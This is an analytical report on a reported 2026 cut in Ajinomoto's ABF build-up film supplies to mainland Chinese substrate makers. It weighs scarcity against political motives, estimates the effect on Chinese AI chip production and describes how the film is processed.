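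The shortage might affect only some grades of film. Ajinomoto develops ABF for individual customers, according to Quartr, and Palliser identifies a type called GL as the standard for AI processors. The company could have enough total capacity and still be short of GL film. That would hurt a buyer of ordinary film only if both types used the same equipment, so that making more GL film meant making less of the other. Ajinomoto is not known to have said how much equipment its grades share. A GL shortage also does not easily explain a cut to any mainland customer that was buying GL film for Chinese AI chips, because a rule that put AI products first should have protected that customer.

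Another possibility is that Ajinomoto was warning about future deliveries rather than announcing that it had already run out, since the reason Zhongtai's analysts quote is "expected" insufficient capacity. With a wait of more than six months, those deliveries would fall in 2027, but Nakamura had promised enough film for that year too. Both statements can be true only if the shortage is temporary, for example because orders have risen before the next stage of the Gunma expansion is ready.

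Buyers can also create a temporary shortage by over-ordering. When deliveries slow, a substrate maker may order more film than it needs in the hope of receiving enough, leaving its supplier with orders well above real consumption. Nakamura's forecast of how much film the industry would use could therefore have been right even if orders for the coming year exceeded what Ajinomoto could make. In that case, a 30% cut in orders might remove mostly excess demand. There is no direct evidence that mainland customers over-ordered, but delivery times reportedly doubled, and such delays can lead buyers to do so.

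Or Ajinomoto may have changed its forecast. Sherri Wang reported that the company raised its full-year forecast on 6 August. According to Quartr's *Ajinomoto Q2 2027 earnings summary*, it raised the forecast again in November, by 35 billion yen for sales and 8 billion yen for business profit. Functional materials were one of the main reasons, and their strength outweighed a weaker outlook for frozen food.

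These revisions show that the business was doing better than managers had expected, but not necessarily because of higher demand for film, since part of the extra income may come from higher prices. If Ajinomoto charged 30% more for all its functional materials from July, it would earn about 23 billion yen more in the year to March 2027, even if it sold no more than the year before. The November revision also came three months after the reported notice, so Ajinomoto may not have had the same information in August.

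Nakamura's view of the market suggests how his forecast could have gone wrong. He thought the real bottleneck might be substrate capacity rather than film. If so, that capacity limits how much film substrate makers can use, and they can use more when they expand. Samsung Electro-Mechanics, a Korean substrate maker, plans to invest about $1.2 billion more in its Vietnamese subsidiary to increase its FC-BGA capacity, according to Song. A film supplier that underestimated such plans would also underestimate its future orders.

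A shortage of ingredients is a less likely cause. Nakamura said in June that tensions in the Middle East could make resin feedstocks and fillers scarce, but that he had seen no direct effect and that buying from several sources was helping. By August the company expected the conflict there to add 25 billion yen to annual costs, according to Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Q1 2027 earnings summary*. That figure covers the whole group, most of which makes food, and concerns the price of materials rather than their availability.

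Nakamura also had reasons to sound confident. Customers who expect a shortage look for alternatives, and admitting that film was scarce would have helped shareholders who wanted him to raise its price. A supplier may well tell a newspaper that it can cope until 2030 while telling a substrate maker to expect less film next year.

The most likely explanation is that Nakamura was describing what Ajinomoto could produce over several years, as it added shifts and equipment, while the notice was about what it could deliver over the next few quarters. If so, the shortage in August was real but should ease well before the Gifu plant opens in 2032. A cut that lasted for years would be much harder to reconcile with what he said.

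### The dispute over price

A seller who is short of goods can raise the price until some buyers give up. In 2026, Ajinomoto's shareholders and managers disagreed about how far to raise the price of ABF. On 31 March, the fund Palliser published a plan calling for an increase of more than 30%. It described Ajinomoto as "The Most Under‑Monetised AI Infrastructure Monopoly" and argued that the plan, which also included changes to the frozen food business, could lift the share price by over 70%.

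Palliser's argument rests on how little the film costs the final buyer. ABF makes up about 10% of the cost of a substrate, and the substrate costs less than 1% of the price of an AI processor, so the film costs less than 0.1% of the processor's price. For a Blackwell processor at $30,000 to $40,000, that is at most $30 to $40, and a 30% increase in the film's price would add no more than $12.

A rough check suggests the real figure is even lower. 中财网 cites an estimate of 4.1 billion yuan for the world market in 2024. Dividing that by Zhongtai's 14.17 million square metres gives an average price of about 290 yuan per square metre. At that price, the 1,152 square centimetres of film in the 2025 package would cost 33 yuan, or about five dollars. Film for AI packages costs more than the average, but it would have to cost several times the average to reach Palliser's upper limit.

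Other suppliers to the substrate industry had already raised their prices. Palliser listed 30% increases by Resonac and Mitsubishi Gas Chemical, which make the copper-clad boards used in substrate cores, and a 20% increase by Nitto Boseki, which makes glass cloth.

Nakamura did not think Ajinomoto should follow them. ABF contains no copper foil or glass fibre, so the rising cost of those materials affected it less. He said that raising its price just because other materials had become more expensive could damage relations with customers. In an interview with the Wall Street Journal on 12 June, which 이 described in July, he said that he had not raised prices and would not do so merely because he could. He argued that people develop ways to avoid using something if it becomes too expensive. He acknowledged that ABF might become more expensive as packages became more complex.

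This is difficult to reconcile with the 30% price rise from the third quarter that DIGITIMES reported, though the two do not strictly contradict each other. The third quarter had not begun on 12 June, so he could still truthfully say that he had not raised prices. He may also have thought the increase was justified by better film or by more expensive solvents, the only ingredients whose prices were clearly rising. But a customer facing a 30% increase would be unlikely to see the restraint he described.

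Investors at the time took his remarks as a refusal. TechNews' *味之素拒漲價 SpaceX 投資明星：AI 瓶頸交易退燒* (2026) reported them alongside a warning from Gavin Baker, who runs the hedge fund Atreides Management, that investors should stop relying so heavily on shares in companies that control AI supply bottlenecks.

Even a 30% price increase would do little to end a shortage. An extra few dollars per processor would not make Nvidia order fewer. Substrate makers would be affected more, since film is a tenth of their costs and the increase would add about 3% to the total, but they could pass some of that on. The buyers most likely to stop buying would be those who make substrates for cheap chips. Ajinomoto would have to raise the price very steeply to drive away enough of them, and Nakamura feared that steep increases would encourage rivals and new technologies. If he would not raise the price that far,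 the company had to decide which customers would get less film than they wanted.

The reported price rise also makes it less likely that Ajinomoto had film to spare when it reportedly cut supply. Its margin was more than 50% before the increase, so it would have given up a large profit on each roll it declined to sell at the new price, unless another customer was waiting to buy that roll.

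## What the evidence shows about the cut and its motive

Both explanations assume that Ajinomoto told mainland customers to expect 30% less film. The evidence for this is weaker than the number of articles suggests, because some of them repeat one another and the rest may all be based on a single unidentified message.

### Counting the sources

On 24 November, 中财网 stated as fact that Ajinomoto had notified mainland customers of a 30% supply cut, crediting a recent research report it did not name. Its figures for world demand, AI's share of that demand and the growth in film per package match those in the Zhongtai note that 中金在线 summarised the next morning, so the two almost certainly count as one source.

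The August forum posts add little evidence. On Saturday 15 August the Eastmoney user 择时选股顺势而为 wrote that "Japan" had cut ABF orders to China by 30%. The earliest known version of the claim, from little more than a day before, named Ajinomoto instead. The post appeared on the board for Wazam, a Chinese company developing its own build-up film. The user expected Wazam to be among the site's five most popular shares by Monday's opening, and said the broker Tianfeng Securities was promoting a profit forecast of 2 billion yuan for the following year. The claim could have started with a broker's message of that kind, but the post doesn't link the 30% figure to Tianfeng.

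On 18 July, four weeks before the first known mention of a cut, 中财网 described the film shortage as an opening for Wazam and Lotus Holdings. Investors therefore already had a reason to buy the shares, and news of a cut to China would have been welcome to shareholders. But the July item also put delivery times for ABF at more than six months, so film was already scarce.

Zhongtai's analysts are harder to dismiss because they quote a reason that the forum users did not give. They had either a separate source or a fuller version of the original message, so the report of a 30% cut may come from two sources or only one.

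The Korean industry sources in Song's article were probably independent of both. They reported that AI products were getting priority, which makes some kind of cut likely but doesn't show that it affected China or that it was 30%.

On 15 August, 中财网 mentioned two listed mainland substrate makers: Fastprint, which had begun making FC-BGA substrates in small batches, and Shennan Circuits, whose products were still going through customers' tests. A stock exchange filing from either company about its film supply could settle the matter, and would be stronger evidence than all the articles so far. Their silence would be much weaker evidence, because the shortage might be too small to require disclosure, and a substrate maker trying to win its first large orders has little reason to announce that it may lack film.

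### What Ajinomoto told investors

Ajinomoto held an earnings call on 6 August, eight days before the claim surfaced. In Ajinomoto's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Masataka Kaji, its head of investor relations, said that sales of functional materials from April to June were 50% higher than a year earlier, and profit was 70% higher. He cited strong demand for ABF in AI servers and networks, and a better product mix. He did not mention a film shortage or Chinese customers in his prepared presentation.

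An analyst from Mizuho Securities asked about an oddity in Ajinomoto's forecast. After a quarter of 50% growth, the company expected sales of 87.5 billion yen in the remaining nine months, only about 10% more than the 79.2 billion yen of the year before. A company that had run out of capacity might well make such a forecast, but Kaji gave a different reason. He said the original forecast had been quite conservative because of the economy and possible risks, and the company had kept to that approach for the rest of the year. He also said demand remained very strong in July to September.

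Ajinomoto raised the forecast again in November, which fits his explanation, although higher prices could also have lifted sales. Quartr's short digest of the November results does not mention China, but it could easily have left out a cut to one group of customers. A cut would not show in the sales figures either, because Ajinomoto could have sold the film elsewhere.

### Whether the 30% was really a price

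Investors already knew the 30% figure from the price notice that DIGITIMES reported in May and from Palliser's demand, which TechNews' *激進投資機構看好味之素壟斷地位，喊 ABF 應調漲逾 30%* (2026) was still reporting on 26 June. Wccftech's *MSG Maker, Ajinomoto, To Raise Prices By 30%* also put the rise in spot prices (for immediate purchases outside long-term contracts) at over 30%. An investor who half remembered one of these reports could have mistaken a price rise for a supply cut.

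The August forecast raises doubt about the price rise. Charging 30% more for all functional materials would alone have lifted sales for the nine months from July to about 103 billion yen, far above the 87.5 billion Ajinomoto forecast. The increase may have covered only some products, or the company may have left it out of a cautious forecast. Wccftech treated the film price rise as a market rumour. Even so, the Taiwanese substrate makers confirmed the notice, which is better evidence than anyone has offered for the cut.

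The August claim probably did not come from confusion with the price rise. Someone would have had to mistake a price increase for a supply cut and also narrow the customers to those in mainland China. One of the August forum users expected price rises to follow the cut, so that user at least saw the two as separate. Zhongtai's analysts also distinguished them, writing that the industry's problem had moved from cost pressure to security of supply.

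### The photoresist rumours of 2025

A similar story had circulated nine months earlier about photoresist, the light-sensitive coating chipmakers use to print circuit patterns. Japanese companies control more than 70% of the world photoresist market. In mid-November 2025, as the quarrel over Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan grew, Chinese social media users claimed that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had stopped shipping photoresist to China.

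TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025), citing Asia Times, explained an obvious flaw in the claim. Canon and Nikon make the machines that print the patterns, not photoresist, and Mitsubishi Chemical supplies only a raw material for it.

The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times carried a more plausible version, alleging that Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka, which do make photoresist, had paused shipments of the ArF type to certain Chinese chip factories. Chipmakers use ArF photoresist for fine patterns and an older type, KrF, for coarser ones. But the paper's industry sources thought the rumours might have started because Shin-Etsu was short of KrF capacity and had restricted supplies to smaller Chinese factories. The Japanese government had not announced an export ban.

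If those sources were right, an ordinary decision about scarce goods had been exaggerated into a Japanese embargo. The ABF report could likewise have exaggerated a notice to one or two small substrate makers. However, the harmless explanation does not completely clear the photoresist companies, because it also came from unnamed people and a shortage of KrF photoresist would not explain a pause in ArF.

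Trade figures are a good test of such a rumour, because high-end photoresist lasts only three to six months and chipmakers can store little of it. A complete halt in November 2025 would have emptied Chinese stocks by about May 2026, and Japan's monthly exports would have fallen long before then. Even a temporary pause by Shin-Etsu in 2021 reportedly reduced efficiency at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, by around 20%. That pause came four years before Takaichi's remarks, so a Japanese supplier could interrupt deliveries to China for reasons other than this quarrel.

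It is more likely than not that Ajinomoto told at least some mainland customers to expect less ABF film. The 30% figure is much less certain, and could be the cut to one customer's supply or someone's estimate.

### What would separate the motives

If Ajinomoto did cut supply, how it treated other customers would be better evidence of its motive than the wording of any notice. The table shows what to expect if it was retaliating, if it was only rationing film, and if film was scarce but politics influenced whose supply it cut.

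| | Retaliation | Rationing | Scarcity and politics together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers outside China | Keep their film | Small buyers and buyers of cheap grades lose film too | Lose less than similar buyers in China |
| Grades cut | All, including film for AI chips | Mostly low-margin grades | Mostly low-margin grades, with Chinese buyers of AI film also at risk |
| When supply recovers | When relations improve | When capacity catches up with orders | Later for China than for others |

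The news from Taiwan is only weak evidence of retaliation. Wccftech described Taiwanese substrate makers as running at full capacity and likely to stay there until the end of 2026, which they could not do without film. That is consistent with retaliation, but also with rationing by customer size, since the three largest makers, Unimicron, Kinsus and Nan Ya PCB, are big customers and would be supplied first. The article also appeared before the second half of the year, too early to show the effect of an August decision.

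The evidence shows that the shortage extended beyond China. Delivery times were lengthening, and Wccftech expected demand for ABF substrates to exceed supply until the end of 2027.

In South Korea, Song called a stable supply of ABF one of the keys to raising substrate output. This is a concern about supply outside China, but Song did not report that any Korean company had lost any film.

A small maker of ordinary substrates in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan would be a much better test than Unimicron. If it also lost about a third of its film, rationing would explain the mainland cut well. But such a loss might go unreported, because the mainland claim spread among people who hoped to profit from Chinese substitutes, and a small Taiwanese company's loss would have no comparable audience. The reported cut may therefore look more specific to China than it was.

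The grades of film that Ajinomoto cut would be just as informative, but no account specifies them. A supplier that wanted to hurt China would have good reason to withhold film for AI chips, which matter most to Beijing. Under the rule Song described, Ajinomoto would instead protect that film and cut the cheaper kinds. The progress of Fastprint and Shennan Circuits suggests that mainland makers still bought little film for advanced packages in August, so many of their orders would have ranked low under that rule. This is only an indication of Ajinomoto's motive.

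It is too early to infer the motive from how long the cut lasts. Relations between China and Japan had not improved by 8 September, when Chan and Yamaguchi reported China's heavy import deposits on a Japanese chip chemical. The film shortage had not ended either by November, when Zhongtai's analysts described both of Ajinomoto's film plants as heavily loaded. If full deliveries to China resumed while the dispute continued, that would point to rationing. If supply recovered everywhere except China, retaliation would become much more plausible.

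### What trade data could show

Customs figures would include any real fall in film shipments, but a 30% cut would be hard to find in them. International customs codes have no separate category for build-up film, so exporters probably declare it under a broad heading for plastic sheets and film. The world market is also small, at roughly 340 million yuan a month in 2024. If mainland China bought a fifth of that, a 30% cut would remove only about 20 million yuan a month from a category that contains many other products.

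The price rise would hide most of the cut in trade figures measured by value. A customer that receives 30% less film at a 30% higher price spends 9% less, so an investigator would have to look at the weight of film traded.

Some film may not appear as trade between Japan and mainland China. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) found a marked increase in Chinese memory chip exports through Hong Kong, perhaps to get around trade restrictions. Film going into China could take the same route. Quartr lists China and Taiwan among Ajinomoto's production and support sites for the film. If workers there finish or repack film from Japan, the customs record would not match deliveries to substrate makers.

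Film ordered in mid-August 2026 was not due until about mid-February 2027, so normal imports that autumn would not disprove a cut in new orders. A sharp fall in imports that autumn would suggest that Ajinomoto had also held back film that customers had already ordered.

### Scarcity with a choice of who loses

In a shortage, a supplier may be unable to fill every order but still be free to choose which ones to fill. Suppose two substrate makers of the same size, one in Suzhou and one in Taiwan, order the same ordinary film, and Ajinomoto can fill only one order. It may favour the Taiwanese company for a reason that isn't political, such as a longer contract or the fact that the company supplies Nvidia.

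Ajinomoto may also think the Suzhou customer is riskier. China had been investigating Japanese dichlorosilane since January, so by August a Japanese seller of chip materials could see that new duties might suddenly hurt its business there. Ajinomoto could give that customer lower priority without wanting to punish anyone. Or an executive may have felt that China should be the one to wait because Beijing was putting pressure on Japanese industry. In every case, the Suzhou customer would receive the same notice, and "expected insufficient capacity" would be true.

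This mixed explanation accounts for more of the evidence than retaliation alone, which doesn't explain the long delivery times or the reported priority for AI products. It also explains better than rationing alone why a notice might go to mainland customers as a group. But that second advantage holds only if the cut was specific to China, which is the least certain part of the report. If Ajinomoto sent similar notices to small customers elsewhere, a political motive isn't needed to explain the cut. Scarcity is the most likely cause on present evidence. Political or supply risk may have further lowered mainland buyers' priority, but the known facts can be explained without it.

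The best test would compare how much film a Chinese substrate maker ordered and received with the same figures for a foreign company buying similar amounts of the same grade. Data from foreign-owned plants on the mainland would also help. If Ajinomoto fully supplied one of them but cut supply to a Chinese-owned neighbour making the same products, lack of capacity could not be the whole reason for the cut.

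The text of the notice would at least settle its date, its scope and what the 30% refers to. Ajinomoto next reports its results on 4 February 2027, shortly before film ordered in August is due to arrive.

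## How much a 30% cut could hurt Chinese chip production

Most coverage of the reported cut has treated it as a blow to China's AI chips. Li wrote that materials such as ABF can be as hard to replace as lithography machines and advanced processors. James called the film "critical" in one version of his headline. Edaily reported that any change in Ajinomoto's film allocation directly affects what substrate makers can produce, because they have almost no other supplier.

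Nobody is known to have made the opposite case in full, but two companies with a stake in the matter have made statements that support it. In June, Nakamura said Ajinomoto could meet demand until 2030, Digital Today reported. Leading Interconnect, a substrate maker in Shenzhen, says its long relationships with suppliers give it priority access to scarce materials, including ABF. It was preparing to sell shares, so it too had a reason to sound calm. Imported substrates, stocks of film and shortages of other chip components could all reduce the effect of a cut.

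### Who makes ABF substrates on the mainland

According to 中财网, the mainland-owned makers Fastprint and Shennan Circuits were at an early stage of production, so they had little FC-BGA output to lose in August 2026. Both were years behind earlier expectations. Wang and Liu (2023), in *封装核心原材料长期紧缺，IC 载板国产替代正当时*, expected Fastprint to start volume production at a Zhuhai plant in the third quarter of that year, with capacity for 2 million substrates a month. Its larger Guangzhou plant was to reach 10 million a month in 2025. Shennan Circuits was spending 6 billion yuan on its own Guangzhou plant, due to open at the end of 2023. A lack of film is unlikely to explain such long delays, since testing uses little of it. But a cut could hold these companies back, because a chip company may hesitate to approve a supplier that cannot promise volume.

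The largest known producers on the mainland belong to Taiwanese groups. The research firm Frost & Sullivan estimated that Qunze Technology, a subsidiary of Unimicron, had 25.3% of the 7.7 billion yuan mainland FC-BGA market in 2025, or about 1.95 billion yuan, according to GMT8 Press' *Qunze Technology Submits Application to Hong Kong Stock Exchange*. Leading Interconnect ranked third, with FC-BGA sales of 967 million yuan. The trade site I-Connect007 identifies its parent as Zhen Ding, a large circuit board maker.

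| Maker | Owner | Mainland sites | Latest known stage of FC-BGA production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qunze Technology | Unimicron, Taiwan | Suzhou, Huangshi, Kunshan | Volume production |
| Leading Interconnect | Zhen Ding, Taiwan | Shenzhen | Volume production |
| AT&S | Austrian company | Chongqing | Current output unclear |
| Fastprint | Mainland company | Zhuhai, Guangzhou | Small batches, August 2026 |
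| Shennan Circuits | Mainland company | Guangzhou | Customers' tests, August 2026 |

Leading Interconnect, which spent 109 million yuan on ABF in 2025, is the clearest example of what a cut could do. It bought the film from a private Japanese company that also sells activated carbon, a description that fits Ajinomoto's film subsidiary. If substrate output fell in proportion to film supply, a 30% cut would reduce the company's film purchases by 33 million yuan and its sales by about 290 million yuan.

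Leading Interconnect could also mass-produce advanced substrates with 26 layers, and products for AI and high-performance computing brought in 301 million of its 372 million yuan of FC-BGA sales in the first quarter of 2026. This weakens one argument that rationing was the motive for the reported cut, namely that mainland makers bought little film for advanced packages. If Ajinomoto had put AI products first, much of Leading Interconnect's film should have been safe.

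A substrate maker that receives less film can also choose which products to protect. AI and high-performance computing made up 81% of Leading Interconnect's FC-BGA sales that quarter. If film use is proportional to sales and the company gave all its remaining film to those products, a 30% cut would reduce their output by about 14%, and production of everything else would stop. A maker that earned only half its sales from AI could maintain all its AI output. No company would abandon all its other customers, so the loss of AI output would be between these results and 30%.

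The effect therefore depends heavily on whom Ajinomoto meant by "mainland customers". A cut limited to Chinese-owned companies would mostly affect businesses that were still testing their products or making small batches. If it also covered Taiwanese-owned plants, it would affect the factories already supplying substrates in volume.

A shortage of ABF would not affect most mainland spending on substrates. FC-BGA substrates, which use ABF, accounted for only 28% of the 27.5 billion yuan mainland market in 2025. The smaller substrates used for phone and memory chips mostly contain a different resin, called BT.

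### Chips on imported substrates

There is no public count of how many Chinese-designed chips use substrates made abroad. Sales figures allow only a rough estimate of the share of mainland China's FC-BGA demand that imports meet.

Since Leading Interconnect ranked third and Qunze first, the second-largest maker must have sold between 967 million and 1.95 billion yuan of FC-BGA substrates in 2025. Together the three sold between 3.9 billion and 4.9 billion yuan, equal to 50% to 63% of mainland demand. But they sold some of their substrates abroad. Leading Interconnect, for example, earned 43% of its total substrate revenue outside the mainland. Smaller makers such as Fastprint had barely begun, so imports probably met at least a third of mainland demand. In another Frost & Sullivan estimate, the mainland market is about 30% larger, which would raise the imported share.

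This is a share of spending in the mainland market, and the share of Chinese-designed chips could be quite different. A Beijing company's processors would not count as mainland demand if they were packaged in Taiwan on Taiwanese substrates, while foreign chips packaged in Suzhou would.

A cut would also do some damage outside China. Leading Interconnect's largest customer in 2025 was a Taiwanese chip packaging company, which provided 36% of its revenue. If the Shenzhen plant made fewer substrates, that company could lose supplies, and so could its customers, wherever they design their chips.

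Chinese chip designers that already import substrates would keep their supply, but others would find it hard to switch to imports. Flora Wang reported that customers had reserved substrate capacity through 2028, so a new Chinese buyer would have to compete for whatever was left. Frost & Sullivan expected world demand for FC-BGA substrates to exceed supply by about 5% in 2026 and 26% in 2030.

A chip designer that lost its substrates from Shenzhen would need time to switch to a foreign maker, such as one in Taiwan, even if that maker had spare capacity. Wang and Liu explain that different chips often need their own substrate designs, and that chip companies put a new supplier through long checks before buying from it.

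Huawei's Ascend processors, the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, are the hardest case to assess. Such chips need large FC-BGA substrates, but Huawei does not publish a list of its substrate suppliers. If mainland plants supply them, a film cut could affect Ascend production. If Huawei imports substrates or has a stock of finished ones, the cut would affect production later or not at all. American sanctions may also make it harder for Huawei than for other Chinese companies to find a replacement abroad.

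### Stocks and larger packages

A substrate maker's stock of film could delay the effect by many months. For example, a company that uses 100 rolls a month and has 300 in stock would receive 70 rolls a month after a 30% cut. It could take the other 30 from its stock each month and maintain its output for ten months.

A growing company would run out sooner. If its film use rose at 31% a year, the rate Zhongtai's analysts forecast for world demand, the same 300 rolls would last a little under eight months. Leading Interconnect sold more than twice as many FC-BGA panels in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. If film use grew that fast, the rolls would last about six months.

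The size of mainland makers' film stocks is unknown. Leading Interconnect's purchases suggest that its stock may have been shrinking before August. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent 25% more on ABF than in an average quarter of 2025, but sold 53% more FC-BGA panels. It may have drawn on film bought earlier. This is weak evidence, because the company may also have wasted less film, paid a lower price or changed its product mix.

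The start date matters as much as the size of the stock. If Ajinomoto cut deliveries immediately, in mid-August 2026, the company in the first illustration would have enough film until mid-June 2027. If the cut applied only to new orders, which take about six months to arrive, its stock would last until December 2027. By then Ajinomoto might have more capacity, or Chinese replacements might be ready.

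Production would fall much further if package makers also moved to larger packages. Suppose a maker receives 70% of its former film and also switches from the advanced package Ibiden described for 2025 to the one Ibiden forecasts for 2028, which needs 2.52 times as much film. The maker could then produce only 28% as many packages as before (0.70 / 2.52 = 0.28).

This second illustration makes the cut look worse than it is. Even with its full supply of film, the maker could produce only 40% as many of the larger packages. The cut lowers that to 28%, which is again a 30% loss. Each larger package also holds more silicon, so the fall in the number of packages overstates the loss of computing power.

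Package size makes the cut harder to absorb, however. Chinese designers who cannot use the most advanced manufacturing processes need more silicon to get the same computing power. If they put more chips in each package, they need larger substrates and more film. A Chinese company could therefore use more film than a foreign rival for the same computing power.

A cut of this size would also hurt a company that is still installing equipment more than one that has stopped growing. Leading Interconnect's FC-BGA lines ran at 93% of installed capacity in the first quarter of 2026, so machinery limited its output as well as film. But it planned to finish equipping its first Shenzhen plant by the end of the year, enough to triple that quarter's output. A second plant of the same capacity was due to open in early 2027. Running both plants at full capacity would take about six times as much film as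 the company was using at the start of 2026, if its products stayed the same. Even without a cut, film supply at the early 2026 level would leave most of the new machines idle.

### Film, wafers and memory

A film shortage reduces the output of AI chips only if film runs out before the other parts do. An AI processor also needs silicon wafers made with an advanced process, and most designs need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of fast memory chips placed beside the processor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has enough advanced wafers for 100 processors, enough HBM for 80 and enough film for 120. It can make 80 processors, and a 30% cut in film would not change that, because enough film would remain for 84. If China had started with film for only 100, the same cut would limit it to 70.

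Worldwide, the bottleneck is shifting from wafer production and HBM to the ABF substrates used in packaging, according to DIGITIMES's *AI chip boom strains ABF substrate supply chain*. That applies best to companies such as Nvidia, which can buy wafers from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Chinese companies face American restrictions on both advanced chipmaking machines and HBM, so wafer production and HBM are more likely to remain bottlenecks in China.

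Trade figures give some evidence that wafer supply still limits chip production. China's imports of wafer-making equipment fell by 13% in the first four months of 2026, while South Korea's rose by 38% and Taiwan's by 28%, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chipbook* (2026). New equipment usually takes between 6 and 18 months to add to output, so lower imports in early 2026 suggest slower growth in late 2026 and 2027, when a film cut would also be taking effect. But the figures include machines for older kinds of chip and leave out machines made in China, so they don't measure how many advanced wafers Chinese factories could produce.

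The evidence on memory is weaker. China's imports of memory chips more than tripled in value in the year to April, but rising prices inflated that figure, and it does not separate HBM from ordinary memory. The argument that HBM limits production before film does rests mainly on the American restrictions, which were meant to keep HBM from Chinese buyers altogether, whereas a film buyer hit by the reported cut would still receive 70% of its supply.

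AI chips also need little film. A million packages of Ibiden's 2025 type would take about 144,000 square metres, assuming one substrate in five fails. That is about 1% of world demand in 2024. The film would cost about 42 million yuan at that year's average price, or 84 million at twice that price. Leading Interconnect alone spent 109 million yuan on film in 2025, and a 30% cut would have left it with 76 million yuan's worth. A million is a round number, not an estimate of Chinese output, and the calculation ignores waste at the edges of panels. Still, it suggests that mainland makers together could find enough film for many AI chips if they prioritised them.

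Chip makers could protect their AI products only if they had the right grade of film, because they cannot freely substitute film intended for laptop chips. A 30% cut spread over every grade would leave room to do this, but a cut that fell entirely on the AI grade could stop production of some AI products even if makers still had ordinary film in stock.

Shortages of HBM or advanced wafers will probably limit China's overall AI chip production before a shortage of film does, though this is tentative because there are no reliable figures for Ascend production or Chinese HBM. Film could limit an individual substrate maker much sooner, particularly one with little stock and rapidly growing orders. It could also become the main limit on national production if China overcame its shortages of wafers and memory. Li's description of ABF as a pressure point may therefore fit 2027 or 2028 better than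 2026.

Makers of less profitable chips are more exposed in the near term. If substrate makers prioritize AI products, they will have less film for personal computer processors, network chips and some car chips, which also use FC-BGA substrates. A small designer of such chips might lose its substrate supply even if the country's AI chip production is unaffected.

### Signs since August

Between August and early December 2026, no mainland substrate maker or chip company is known to have reported losing output because of the cut. The cut may never have happened, but it may also have applied only to new orders, or companies may have been covering it from stock. It is less likely that Ajinomoto suddenly withheld film from makers with no reserves, because missed deliveries to chip companies would have been hard to keep quiet for almost four months.

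Higher film prices in China would not show that supply had fallen. After the price rise that DIGITIMES reported, a mainland company would have paid more even if it received every roll it ordered.

Comparing substrate prices on the mainland and in Taiwan could be more revealing. Leading Interconnect's average price for an FC-BGA panel was 7,866 yuan in the first quarter of 2026, almost the same as in 2025. Taiwanese prices were well below their 2022 peak that spring, and SemiAnalysis thought they could rise further as demand grew. An increase in both places after August would therefore be weak evidence that the cut had an effect. A much larger increase on the mainland would suggest a local shortage, unless makers there had moved to more expensive products.

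Delays to new factories may appear before any fall in production. Leading Interconnect's second plant is due to start in the first quarter of 2027, about when film ordered in August 2026 should arrive. If the plant opens with equipment installed and customers waiting but produces very little, a film shortage would be one of the likelier causes, along with the usual faults of a new production line.

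## Why the film is hard to copy

A substrate maker that runs short of ABF cannot easily switch to another brand. The film has to melt, harden, survive a laser and hold copper, then insulate the wiring of a working computer for years. Changing the recipe to improve one of these properties often worsens another. Still, Sekisui Chemical reportedly sells a rival film in volume.

### What the film goes through

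The film arrives on a roll. According to *Newer PCB Materials* (Holden, 2019), the resin is 15 to 100 micrometres thick (a human hair is roughly 70) and sits between a plastic carrier and a thinner cover film. The substrate maker dries the core at 130°C for half an hour, peels off the cover and presses the resin onto the core's copper wiring in a vacuum.

During this lamination, the resin must flow into every gap between the wires. *Resin Composition* (Nakamura, Tsurui and Tatsumi, 2017), an Ajinomoto patent whose inventors include the company's present chief executive, gives suitable conditions as 60 to 160°C for 20 to 400 seconds, at less than 3% of normal air pressure. At its runniest, the resin should have a viscosity between 100 poise, about that of honey, and 12,000 poise. Resin that stays too thick leaves voids and an uneven surface (Uchida, Kanazawa and colleagues, *Novel Photo Imageable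 Film for RDL Application*). If it is too runny, the layer becomes uneven in thickness, and the wires above and below it may end up too close together.

The maker then bakes the film to harden it. One schedule in the patent is half an hour at 100°C, half an hour at 175°C and an hour and a half at 190°C. Leftover solvent has to escape during the baking, or the layers can separate.

Even the film's plastic carrier can affect how well copper adheres. In *Circuit board manufacturing method*, two other Ajinomoto researchers, 佐藤 and 依田 (2026), studied thin films that contained at least 60% mineral filler and were baked with the carrier left on. They found that copper adhered well afterwards only if the carrier let very little water vapour through. The substrate maker throws the carrier away, so a rival who took apart a finished substrate would find no trace of it.

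Next, a laser burns small holes, called vias, through the hardened film to the copper below. *Ajinomoto Build-Up Film (ABF) ICP Applications*, from the laser company MKS, shows holes 50 and 60 micrometres wide in three grades of ABF. Conventional ultraviolet lasers cannot make holes narrower than 20 micrometres in epoxy film, according to Uchida and colleagues, so finer wiring requires more expensive lasers.

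The laser can leave a smear of resin at the bottom of the hole. If any smear remains, it separates the new copper from the old and the connection may fail. *Polymers in Electronic Packaging* (Gotro, 2018) describes its removal, known as desmearing. The maker swells the resin with a solvent and attacks it with oxidising chemicals, which also roughen the film's surface. This roughening must be slight and even, because copper grips poorly if the surface is too smooth, and fine wires are hard to form if it is too rough.

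Electroplating works only on a surface that already conducts, so the maker first uses a chemical reaction to coat the film with a very thin layer of copper. It covers this seed layer with a mask, opens the mask where the wires will go, and plates thicker copper into the openings. It then strips the mask and etches away the exposed seed copper. Engineers call this the semi-additive process because it adds thick copper only where the wires will be.

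If the film's surface is too rough, seed copper stays in the pits and can short-circuit neighbouring wires. Longer etching removes it but also eats into the wires, which may be only 5 micrometres wide and 5 micrometres apart. If the surface is too smooth, the wires can peel off. 佐藤 and 依田 specify a peel strength of at least 0.3 kilograms-force per centimetre, so a copper strip one centimetre wide could hold a 300-gram weight without peeling.

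For a 9-X-9 substrate, the maker repeats this sequence nine times on both faces of the core. The innermost layers also have to survive the baking of all the later ones, so small differences between films add up. If each of the 18 layers has a 98.8% chance of being good, and faults occur independently, about 80% of the substrates will be good (0.988¹⁸ ≈ 0.80), which is roughly Palliser's figure for large substrates. A film that lowered each layer's chance by one percentage point would reduce the yield to 67%.

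### The properties that matter

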